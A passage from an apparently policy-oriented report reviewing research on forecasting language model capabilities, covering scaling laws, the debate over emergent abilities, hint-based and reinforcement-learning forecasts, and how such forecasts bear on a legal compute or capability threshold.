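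Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much predictability is lost when a model's probabilities are converted into a benchmark score. For about 90% of the questions on ARC-Challenge, the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute (1 would be a perfect correlation). When they compared the correct answer with the other choices, only about 40% of the questions met that standard. Scoring each answer as simply right or wrong weakened the correlation further. Using the Brier score, which gives partial credit according to the probabilities, did not restore the predictability lost in the comparison with wrong answers.

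Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such fluctuations don't average out, even over a long test. When probability moves from one wrong answer to another, the result flips only if one of them was a serious competitor to the right answer, and these effects have no reason to cancel across questions. The smooth averages that Krajewski and colleagues found seem to conflict with this, possibly because the probabilities of wrong answers also change fairly regularly as models grow within a single training recipe. Schaeffer and colleagues found some sign of this regularity, since the probabilities of right and wrong answers tended to rise together, but for any given probability of the right answer, those of the wrong ones varied by many orders of magnitude.

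The mechanism applies to multiple-choice tests and doesn't explain failed forecasts on tasks such as writing a program, which have no list of wrong answers. On those tasks, a model may still be unable to finish after small gains in probability.

### Equal loss on the same data

Loss is quite dependably linked to ability among models trained on the same data. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 6,000 checkpoints from models that differed in size, design, training settings and data. Models that had learned from the same data and had the same loss on general text also had about the same loss on the correct answers to test questions. This was true even between Llama, which is a transformer like most current language models, and Mamba, which has a very different design.

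The link no longer held when the training data changed. The table shows six of the models, each with about 420 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens.

| Training text | Design | Average loss on general text | Average loss on test answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educational web pages (FineWeb-Edu) | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| Educational web pages (FineWeb-Edu) | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
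| Ordinary web pages (C4) | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| Ordinary web pages (C4) | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| A mixed collection (The Pile) | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| A mixed collection (The Pile) | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |

The two Llama models trained on web pages had the same average loss on general text, but the one trained on educational pages did much better on the test answers. It also did better than the models trained on The Pile, even though those models had lower loss on general text.

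Even when models are trained on the same data, the correspondence between equal loss and similar ability does little to predict the abilities of a model that will reach a record low loss, because no earlier model with that loss exists to test. *Small-Scale Experiments*, by Lourie and colleagues, relies on this correspondence and points out that it holds even when capabilities are hard to know in advance. They see it as a way to improve a model without predicting its capabilities.

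Loss on the correct answers is also not the same as a score. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that one Mamba model's loss on ARC-Challenge followed a smooth curve even though its accuracy never rose above chance. A developer watching that curve would have seen steady progress but would not have known when accuracy would start to improve.

### Getting a signal from models that fail

If every small model scores close to zero on a task, their scores show no trend to extend to larger models. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) partly solves this problem by making the test easier in steps, so that even weak models get some answers right, and studying how the score depends on the amount of help and the amount of compute.

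The researchers tried three kinds of hint. The first gives the model the start of a worked solution, and the second gives it the whole solution with some words hidden. In the third, a stronger model that has been given the solution influences each word the weaker model chooses. For all three, scores rose smoothly with more help, and more help had much the same effect as more compute. They could therefore fit one formula to all the results, then set the amount of help to zero to forecast how a larger model would score without hints.

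Their clearest test used the Delphi models from the Marin project. The largest had a final loss within 0.2% of the forecast, but an ordinary scaling law was much less accurate at forecasting its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model solves 25.9% of them. Using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute, the scaling law gave a forecast 13 points too low, an error of about half the true score. Adding models with up to a tenth of its compute only reduced the error to 12 points. With hints from the stronger model, the small models alone were enough to get within 3 points.

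Hints reduced the median forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3 across several model families and three mathematics and expert-knowledge tests. In one case, a forecast without hints, based on the two smallest models in a family, predicted that the largest would score almost 100% on a mathematics competition, but it scored 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

The method needs a worked solution for every problem, and the most successful version also needs a suitable stronger model to give the hints. It also needs several copies of each small model, started from different random numbers. The average error on the Delphi ladder was 3.3 points with extra copies and 10.2 with only one copy of each. All of these forecasts were of models that already existed. A developer forecasting an ability that no model has yet would have to get the solutions from human experts, and could not check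 the result until after the run.

### Learning the shape of task curves

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a small neural network instead of a single formula to forecast how a model's task scores will develop. They trained it on 9,504 score histories, covering 66 tasks and models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. Its inputs are the model's scores so far and the probabilities the model gives to individual words, which contain information that an average loss discards.

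The network's forecasts were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for the usual logistic curves. The logistic curves had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers gave them the model's true future loss, which a real forecaster would have to estimate. The network also worked on families of models it had not been trained on, where the older formulas' errors were about four times as large as on familiar families. Its margins of error were reasonable, since the ranges that should have contained 80% of the results contained 77.6%.

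But the network needs data from the first 20% of a training run before it can forecast that run. It would help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but not whether to start one.

The same is true of a warning signal that *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes, which indicates when in a run an ability will emerge. An early version assumed a fixed delay between the signal and the ability. It passed two blind tests but failed when the researchers varied the training settings further. A revised version assumes that the signal comes at a fixed fraction of the time to emergence, about 84% in 80 runs, and it was right in all five runs of another blind test. If that fraction held for a large model whose ability was going to emerge on day 50, the developer would get the warning around day 42. The developer could still stop the run then, but would already have spent most of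 the money needed to reach day 50.

### Forecasting gains from reinforcement learning

Most of these methods cover only the main training run. The forecasts with hints included post-trained models, but they predicted the scores of larger finished models from those of smaller ones, not how much a given amount of post-training would add. Reinforcement learning now accounts for many of the most important abilities of language models, including long reasoning and tool use, and developers have greatly increased the compute they use for it. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports a more than tenfold increase in this compute between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models.

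They spent over 400,000 hours of processor time looking for a scaling law for this stage. Their formula is again S-shaped:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" uses a curve to relate the share of problems a model solves to the compute used in reinforcement learning. The curve depends on the share solved before that training, the ceiling the score approaches, the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and the steepness of the rise. When fitted to the first 50,000 processor-hours of a run on mathematics problems, the curve closely forecast the results of the next 50,000. For a larger model, a fit to the first 16,000 hours gave a good forecast up to 45,000.

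These forecasts extrapolate by a factor of two or three from earlier results in the same run. The formula also assumes a fixed model and fixed training data, and Khatri and colleagues measured success on problems of the same type as those in training. Different recipes had different ceilings. In one case, doing part of the calculation with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some methods that looked better at first had lower ceilings. A developer who switched to a new recipe would have to run it for a while before estimating its ceiling.

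A forecast from smaller models to a larger one is closer to what a developer would need before a training run. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) fitted a law to models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters and used it to estimate how efficiently a 72-billion-parameter model would learn mathematics. The estimate was close, which is encouraging, but the larger model was little more than twice the size of the largest one used to fit the law, and the test again covered only mathematics.

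Abilities outside the training subject change much less regularly. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. The researchers also fitted curves to the early part of training and found that how well these predicted later results depended on the mix of training problems and on the test. These findings suggest that a developer who trains a model on mathematics would find it hard to predict whether it will also become better at breaking into computers.

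The effect of the training also depends on how many attempts the model gets. On a planning puzzle, the training raised Qwen's success rate on a single attempt from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. More often, especially in mathematics, Cheng and colleagues saw the single-attempt rate rise but the share solved over many attempts fall. An attacker who can check each result automatically may need only one success in a thousand attempts, so a forecast of the single-attempt rate could even be wrong about whether the risk rises or falls. Krajewski and colleagues offer a formula for repeated attempts at programming problems, with an average relative error of about 8%, but it covers models before reinforcement learning.

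### Whether anyone has forecast a dangerous capability

These experiments mostly test models on school mathematics, general knowledge, science questions and short programs. None of them forecast a clearly dangerous capability before a training run and then checked the forecast against the finished model. Programming is the closest to a dangerous capability because it helps people write attack software, but writing a short Python function takes far less skill than breaking into a protected network.

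*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describes attempts to forecast whether a model will memorise a particular passage of its training text, which matters for privacy. Researchers have also used a small sample of questions to forecast what a model's most extreme responses will look like when people ask it far more questions, but this method applies to a model that already exists. The survey also describes an "emergence law", which uses the effect of fine-tuning on small models to predict whether an ability will have emerged in models trained with up to four times as much compute. A developer could in principle apply this law to a dangerous skill, but only to forecast a short way ahead.

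The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) uses it to estimate the dangerous capabilities of finished models. A developer could give the same questions to small models of increasing size and extrapolate to a larger one. The forecast would face the problem of wrong answers that Schaeffer and colleagues identified. It would also cover only knowledge, and a model that can answer questions about pathogens may still be unable to guide someone through making one.

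Results on more realistic tests are harder to forecast because the tests are long and expensive, and small models would presumably fail them completely. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at a British government hacking exercise costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a leading model, and safety tests often need many attempts to detect rare behaviour. They suggest giving a model the first part of a successful attack as a kind of hint and letting it finish, but they did not try this. They call safety tests a particularly worthwhile subject for future work.

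OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it planned to register forecasts for various capabilities before large training runs, and hoped other developers would do the same. If developers did this for dangerous capabilities and published the results, courts and legislators would have a record of how often such forecasts succeed.

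## The dispute over sudden jumps in ability

On some tasks, every small model fails and then a larger one succeeds. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether these jumps come without warning or are only a product of how researchers score the tasks. If they come without warning, a developer could plan an ordinary increase in compute and end up with a forbidden capability. But if scoring produces the jumps, a developer who measured more carefully might have predicted the capability.

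### What counts as an emergent ability

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definition of an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. Models score no better than guessing until training compute reaches some level, and much better beyond it. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such an ability just by extrapolating from smaller models.

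They collected dozens of examples from earlier work. The table gives the scale at which some of them appeared.

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after training to write out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10^19 |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Mathematics word problems, with a prompt to reason in steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
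| Academic exam questions (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Answering questions truthfully (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Telling which sense of a word a sentence uses (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The Word in Context test is an example of experts misreading a failure. GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected the network's design or its training. They suggested trying a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. But Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design as GPT-3, improved sharply on the test when it was trained with about ten times as much compute as a smaller version.

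The scale at which an ability appears also varies between developers. A version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than random guessing on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA had not, although both were more than twice its size and were trained with more compute. Wei and colleagues suggest that better data and differences in design may explain this. A developer who predicts when an ability will appear from the scale at which it appeared in someone else's model could therefore see it at a much smaller scale than expected.

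### The mirage argument

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right, and a single wrong token spoils it. If a model gets each token right with probability p, the answer has n tokens and the errors are independent, then

accuracy = p^n

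For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance of getting each token right | Average wrong tokens per answer | Share of whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

From the first row to the second, the model makes two fewer mistakes per answer, but its score hardly changes. From the third to the fourth, it makes about one fewer mistake, and its score rises from 35% to 90%. A researcher who plotted only the last column would see a sudden jump, although the model had been improving all along.

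The same algebra helps explain why some forecasts of task scores work. Suppose the loss per token falls as a power law, (c/N)^α, where N is the number of parameters and c and α are positive constants. Since p = e^(−loss),

−ln(accuracy) = n × (c/N)^α

Taking the logarithm turns the apparent jump back into a power law. The formulas used to forecast GPT-4's coding results and Krajewski's benchmark scores rely on the same transformation.

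A short test makes the illusion of a sudden jump worse because it can miss a weak ability. A model that gets one answer in a thousand right has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. On a test of 10,000 questions, it would get about ten right, and a researcher could see that it had some ability.

Schaeffer and his co-authors acknowledge that real token errors are not independent. If a model always got either every token in an answer right or every token wrong, whole-answer accuracy would equal per-token accuracy, and the scoring would create no jump. The formula therefore explains how scoring could create the illusion of a jump, but only experiments can establish how often this happens.

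"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports three kinds of test. In the first, GPT-3 models of four sizes multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. The share of completely correct answers jumped as the models got larger, but the number of wrong tokens in the same answers fell steadily. With more test questions, even the smallest model got whole answers right more often than chance would predict.

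Schaeffer and colleagues next examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from many contributors. At most five of its 39 preferred scoring methods showed signs of a jump. Two all-or-nothing methods accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed by hand. One requires an exact match with the correct answer, and the other checks whether the model's most probable choice is correct. When Schaeffer's team rescored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, the jumps in its scores disappeared.

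Finally, the researchers created jumps on purpose. They used small networks that compress and rebuild pictures, whose average error falls steadily as the networks grow. When the researchers instead counted only the pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

One of the best-known jumps fits this account fairly well. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), cites results on three-digit addition in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the answers right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. If each answer has three digits and the errors are independent, the accuracy per digit was about 22%, 43% and 93%. It rose 21 points with the first doubling in size and another 50 points over the next nearly four doublings. That is a fairly steady improvement, and the jump looks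 larger than it was because the figures include no models between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters.

Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that the choice of measurement had produced some of the reported emergent abilities, but they left open the possibility that language models can have emergent abilities.

### Jumps that remain under finer measures

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell even while the models' scores stayed near chance. But they could not tell from this how large a model would have to be before its score began to rise.

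The finer measure may also track the wrong thing. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. As its digit errors fall, the model may be learning what a plausible sum looks like without yet being able to add. However, some of the evidence for jumps under continuous measures is weak. For example, researchers scored French-to-English translation by the short runs of words that a translation shares with a reference version. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, that score changes sharply when the error rate changes slightly.

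In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) object to using the Brier score, on which lower is better. On a four-choice test, a model that always puts all its probability on the first choice scores 1.5 on average, and one that gives each choice a quarter scores 0.75. Neither model has learned anything about the questions, so a fall from 1.5 to 0.75 can look like steady progress when a model has learned only to spread its guesses. Du and colleagues suspect that something like this happened with LaMDA, and that only the largest version did better than guessing.

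"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" reports an experiment on models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, all trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The paper compares their scores on twelve benchmarks with their training loss throughout training. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the GSM8K mathematics problems, every model stayed at the level of guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, after which its scores climbed.

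Du and colleagues repeated the analysis of the two exams using the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score. On both measures, the models still did no better than guessing until the same tipping point. This is the best evidence against the idea that a finer measure always reveals earlier progress. Performance rose gradually after that point, so "jump" is slightly misleading. But a forecaster's main difficulty is that the flat stretch before the rise gives no indication of where it will end.

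A developer who knew the tipping point could use a loss forecast to estimate how much compute it would take to reach it. But Du and colleagues found the figure of 2.2 by training models past it. Like other links between loss and ability, it holds only for models trained on the same data, so another developer cannot simply reuse it. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers adapted two copies of a Llama model to Basque, one with Basque text alone and one with some English mixed in. The copies had almost the same loss on Basque. The copy trained with some English gained eight points on a set of tests between steps 2,000 and 4,000 of training, while the other never improved sharply.

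Some sudden changes appear in the loss itself. Gu and colleagues, whose work the survey summarises, mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. Until the biographies made up a certain share of the text, a model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. They attribute this to the model's limited capacity, which training devotes to whatever reduces the overall loss most. They also found that the frequency at which a model starts to retain a fact falls with model size according to a power law, and they checked this on facts from Wikipedia. A sudden change can therefore be predictable. A developer might use such a law to estimate when a model will retain rare technical facts, although most dangerous skills require more than memory.

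*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary. These measures describe features of a model's text rather than a useful ability.

### Identical plans with different results

Researchers usually train one model at each size, so they cannot tell how much of a jump is due to luck. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of models at each size. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, a number that determines the starting values of the parameters and the order of the training data.

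Zhao and colleagues taught small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, copies trained from different random seeds fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. The share of successful copies rose gradually with size. With only one seed per size, however, a researcher might see either a smooth curve or a sharp jump, depending on which group each model fell into. The two groups remained when the team used a continuous measure based on the worst loss on any token in the answer.

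Repeating this with full-size language models would cost far too much. Instead, the researchers took a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, randomised its last attention layer and its output layer, and trained 80 copies on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored close to zero. When they made up 10%, some copies scored near zero and the rest scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. When they made up more than 20%, every copy scored about 25% or higher. A model three times as large did so consistently with only 10% questions.

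These results come from toy models and partly rebuilt ones. In the MMLU experiment, the copies differed mainly in whether they had learned to answer in the required format, which is a much simpler skill than knowing the answers. Nobody has trained a leading model 80 times to see whether its more advanced abilities vary the same way.

Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang studied nearly 6,000 entries from public leaderboards and found no sharp jump on any of twelve benchmarks. Individual results could still be abrupt, because an average over many models would look smooth even if each model either had an ability or lacked it.

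Chance also limits what a developer can learn from a trial run. Suppose a small model has a 20% chance of acquiring an ability. A single trial would fail to produce it 80% of the time, and ten trials with different random seeds would all fail about 11% of the time. A failed trial is therefore only weak evidence that a larger model will lack the ability. Since the developer will train the large model only once, the most they can honestly forecast may be the probability that it will have the ability.

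### How far ahead researchers have seen a jump coming

The most direct attempt to forecast a jump is the "emergence law", from Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They started with models that did no better than guessing and fine-tuned them on examples of the task. After fine-tuning, the ability appeared in weaker models than before, and the more examples the researchers used, the weaker those models could be. They fitted a curve to this relationship:

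E(D) = k × (ln D)^α + C

E is the loss at which the ability appears, D is the number of examples, and k, α and C are fitted constants. The researchers reduced D to the few examples in an ordinary prompt to forecast when a model will have the ability without fine-tuning.

They fitted the curve to partly trained versions of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. The forecast was within 0.1 of the loss at which the ability appeared on all four tests. They then removed the stronger partly trained versions from the fit to see how early a forecast could succeed. The last column of the table shows what the same ratios would imply for an ability that first appears at 10^25 operations, the threshold for the Sanders–Casar bill's pause.

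| Test | How far ahead the forecast worked | Compute already spent on the largest model in the fit |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times the compute | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times | 4.3 × 10^24 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times | 5.3 × 10^24 |

In the worst case, the developer would need a model already trained with more than half the compute of the one it wanted to predict. Snell and colleagues say that this falls far short of the thousandfold range of OpenAI's coding forecast for GPT-4, and that high-stakes decisions may need much more advance warning. OpenAI had an easier task because its smaller models already solved some of the problems.

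An error of 0.1 in the loss can also be large in practice. Snell and colleagues applied their method to APPS, a set of hard programming problems. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of them. Snell and colleagues predicted that the ability would appear once the loss had fallen by about another 0.15. They estimated that this would take a model with about 325 billion parameters (range 250 billion to 500 billion), more than four times as many as the Llama 2 model had. They could not check the forecast because no such model existed.

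A second approach is to look for very rare successes. PassUntil, a method that Berti and colleagues describe, has a model attempt each problem repeatedly until an answer passes, and uses the number of attempts to estimate the success rate. A forecaster can then measure and extrapolate from a success rate of one in 10,000, which an ordinary test would record as zero. But to see ten successes at that rate, a developer needs about 100,000 attempts and an easy way to check each one. A program can check whether code runs but not whether a recipe for a pathogen would work. The researchers tested PassUntil only on models of up to 2.4 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about forecasts for leading models.

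Researchers have also found that an average score can stay flat while scores on easy and hard questions change. Wu and Lo, whose work the survey also covers, sorted MMLU questions by difficulty. As models grew, scores on hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on easy ones rose, dipped and rose again. These trends roughly cancelled out until both were rising, and the overall score then climbed sharply. Forecasts from separate curves for easy and hard questions were more accurate than those from the usual S-shaped curve. But the method needs past results to sort the questions and find the turning points, and a developer would not have such results for a new ability.

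### A capability line is a pass-or-fail metric

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the mirage in general terms. When a score changes smoothly, the answer to whether it exceeds a threshold can still change abruptly. A legal capability line sets such a threshold. Researchers can switch to a smoother measure when an all-or-nothing one is misleading, but a court has to decide whether the defendant's system had the forbidden capability. Snell and colleagues make a similar point about policy, where the measure that matters may be inherently discontinuous.

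Suppose a law bans any system that can complete a particular ten-step cyberattack at least half the time, and that errors at each step are independent. A system would reach this threshold at a success rate of about 93.3% per step. If the developer forecasts 92%, it expects the system to complete 43% of attacks and be legal. If the true rate is 94%, the system completes 54% and is illegal. A forecast within two points is very good by the standards of this research, but here it would lead the developer to the wrong legal conclusion. If the developer had forecast 60% per step, the system would complete less than 1% of attacks, and an error of two points would make no legal difference. Smooth progress therefore helps a developer far from the threshold much more than one close to it.

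The example also depends on the words "at least half the time". Many descriptions of a capability give no success rate, and "can" might mean once in a thousand attempts. By that standard, the small GPT-3 models that seemed unable to add could already add, since they occasionally got the right answer. The research on fine-tuning raises the same difficulty, because a law might cover systems that someone "can easily" modify to cross the line, as the sponsors' summary says the bill does. The relevant point may then be the earlier one at which a fine-tuned model succeeds.

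Smooth progress also matters because it can leave a record. Suppose a developer's last three models completed 50%, 60% and 70% of the steps in the attack. They would have completed about 0.1%, 0.6% and 3% of whole attacks, so a test that scored only whole attacks might have shown almost nothing. But a developer that had measured the steps would know that each model came closer than the last. A prosecutor could use those results as evidence that the developer was aware of the risk, even if it could not predict which training run would produce a model that could reliably carry out the attack.

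Some abilities appear without such a warning. Du and colleagues' models showed no useful progress on the two exams before the tipping point, even on the finer measures, so a developer who looked in good faith could have found no sign of the coming jump. If Zhao and colleagues' results hold for larger models, two developers could follow the same plan and see the same warning signs, yet only one would end up with a forbidden system because their runs started from different random numbers.

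## How past trends and forecasts compared with what happened

In a controlled experiment, researchers keep the training recipe fixed while they make the model larger. Developers keep changing their recipes, so the record of released models is a harder and more realistic test of prediction. That record also includes some forecasts that people published before they knew the result. These are stronger evidence than a curve drawn through past data, because nobody could have adjusted them to fit the result.

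### Trends across many developers' models

Few people can afford to train a series of models of increasing size, but anyone can test the models that developers release. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected scores for 77 models from 21 families. A family is a set of models, such as Llama 2, that one developer trained in much the same way at different sizes.

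Developers differ greatly in how much ability they get from the same amount of training compute, which complicates plotting every model's score against its compute. The table shows two pairs of models from the collection. The models in each pair used similar amounts of compute.

| Model | Training compute | Academic exam (MMLU) | Short Python functions (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | 2.2 × 10^22 | 26% | 12% |
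| Phi-2, 2.7 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 | 58% | 49% |
| BLOOM, 176 billion | 3.9 × 10^23 | 31% | 12% |
| Qwen1.5, 14 billion | 3.4 × 10^23 | 69% | 40% |

On the exam, Pythia does about as well as guessing, while Phi-2 gets more than half the answers right. BLOOM used about 17 times as much compute as Phi-2 and still did much worse. Phi-2 has an advantage because its developer trained it on text written by other models, and its compute figure leaves out the compute used to write that text. Even so, a forecaster who knew only a model's compute could be wrong by 30 or 40 points on a familiar exam.

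Ruan and colleagues get round this by describing each model by its test results instead of its compute. They take its scores on up to eight standard tests and reduce them to three numbers using principal component analysis, a technique for combining overlapping measurements into a smaller set. The three numbers account for about 97% of the variation between models. The first, roughly an average of all the tests, accounts for nearly 80%, and the others mainly reflect reasoning and programming.

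Within a family, each of these numbers, S, tends to rise steadily with the logarithm of training compute, C:

S = θ × ln C + ν

The constants θ and ν differ between families, because some developers turn compute into ability more efficiently than others. The score on a harder task then follows an S-shaped curve that all the families share:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)))

Each β sets how much one of the three numbers matters for the task, and α shifts the whole curve. Programming ability mattered a great deal in tests of agents, where a model has to take a series of actions.

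The researchers fitted these curves to the 47 models trained with the least compute and used them to predict the scores of the other 30. The predictions were accurate on several tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, even though many of the weaker models did only slightly better than guessing. For the agent tests, the researchers left the best performers out of the fit instead, because the compute used to train the leading models was secret. They predicted GPT-4's results well from those of much weaker models.

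But GPT-4 was already a year old, so the researchers also ran a fairer test. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The forecasts held up well for the emergent tasks but were somewhat off for school mathematics problems when the models answered without writing out their reasoning. In a separate check on an agent test, the researchers held back a fifth of the models, and the forecasts for these were rather low.

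The main drawback for a developer planning a training run is that the formulas require the new model's own scores on the standard tests, so they can't help until there is a checkpoint to test. An earlier forecast would have to start from the planned compute and the developer's own smaller models. Ruan and colleagues tried this with two model families, and in each case the forecast was accurate on one task and inaccurate on another.

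### The best results from a given amount of compute

A more recent study, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), starts from the compute budget, which a developer does know in advance. It estimates how good a model could become after post-training if its main training run used a given amount of compute. The estimate is a score that about 98% of models with that much compute should fall below, not a prediction of any one model's score.

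The study covered about 5,000 models from public leaderboards and another 2,400 that the researchers tested themselves. Many of these are versions of the same base model that different people post-trained in different ways, so the best of them show how much outsiders can improve a model once they have it. The study is therefore unusually relevant to a law that covers systems someone "can easily" modify.

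The boundary is again S-shaped:

boundary = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + b × log₁₀C)))

Here y₀ is the lowest level of the boundary, y₀ + L is its ceiling, and a and b set where it rises and how steeply. The researchers fit the boundary with a penalty that is 49 times as large for a model above it as for one equally far below. The boundary therefore lies near the top of the data, though some exceptional results can remain above it.

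The researchers sorted the leaderboard models into four periods by date, fitted a boundary to each period, and checked each boundary against models from the next period. The table gives the estimated boundary for models trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold for the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10^24 operations | How well earlier boundaries held |
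|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 82.8% | Too low at first |
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 70.0% | Well |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 56.3% | Well |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 53.9% | Too low, and kept rising |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps about a long text | 53.5% | Well |
| GPQA | Advanced science questions | 42.4% | Well |

"Well" means that the share of later models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This is a loose standard, because if 96% of models fall below the boundary, 4% exceed it, which is twice the intended 2%. The measure also does not sharply separate good forecasts from bad ones. Across the six tests, a flat boundary that ignored compute missed the intended 98% by an average of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped one.

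The forecasts also looked only a short way ahead. Each period after the first lasted three months, and the researchers compared models only at levels of compute that appeared in both periods. Their results are therefore a reasonable guide to what a developer can expect from an amount of compute that many others have already used. They are little help in predicting what will happen in a run larger than any before it, where a new and dangerous ability seems most likely to appear first.

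Zhang and colleagues also ran their own tests, which cover a longer period because they include models released as late as March 2026, a year after the leaderboard closed. On most of the benchmarks, even the best of these models scored below the old boundary. The main exceptions were again in mathematics, where the largest models had improved most.

Mathematics also shows that a forecast based on model size can fail badly when developers find better methods. Zhang and colleagues estimated the boundary for models with 13 billion parameters at the start and end of their data, which run from 2022 to 2026. It rose from 3% to 94% on the mathematics test and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Better post-training probably explains much of the difference between the two increases, because models without it score far below the boundary on mathematics but close to it on tests of knowledge.

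Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new kind of recipe could shift the boundary. Their method would detect the shift when too many new models scored above the line, but by then those models would already exist. Researchers also cannot use a collection of many developers' models to explain why one did better than another, because the models differ in data, design and post-training all at once. The collection also leaves out models that developers never released. A company that knows its recipe is unusually good should expect to do better than predictions based on the collection, but it cannot use the collection to work out by how much.

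### A general trend that sped up

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, the group reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anyone could have extended that trend to forecast the general capability of the best models a few months later, without knowing who would build them or how.

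According to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, above the earlier trend and five points higher than the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable came out about two months after Astra, whereas a five-point gain would have taken a little over four months at the earlier rate. Records rise in steps, so two releases are too few to establish a new rate.

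Other evidence suggests that the pace has changed, at least at one company. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, based on staff interviews and internal data that the company supplied over about 11 weeks, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). If help from AI explains much of the increase, as METR's researchers thought, forecasts based on trends from before AI did much of the research will tend to give dates that are too late.

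An error of a few months is still quite small for a forecast of general ability. But because the index is an average, a developer cannot use it to predict which abilities will account for the next five-point rise.

### Experts' forecasts of when AI would match virologists

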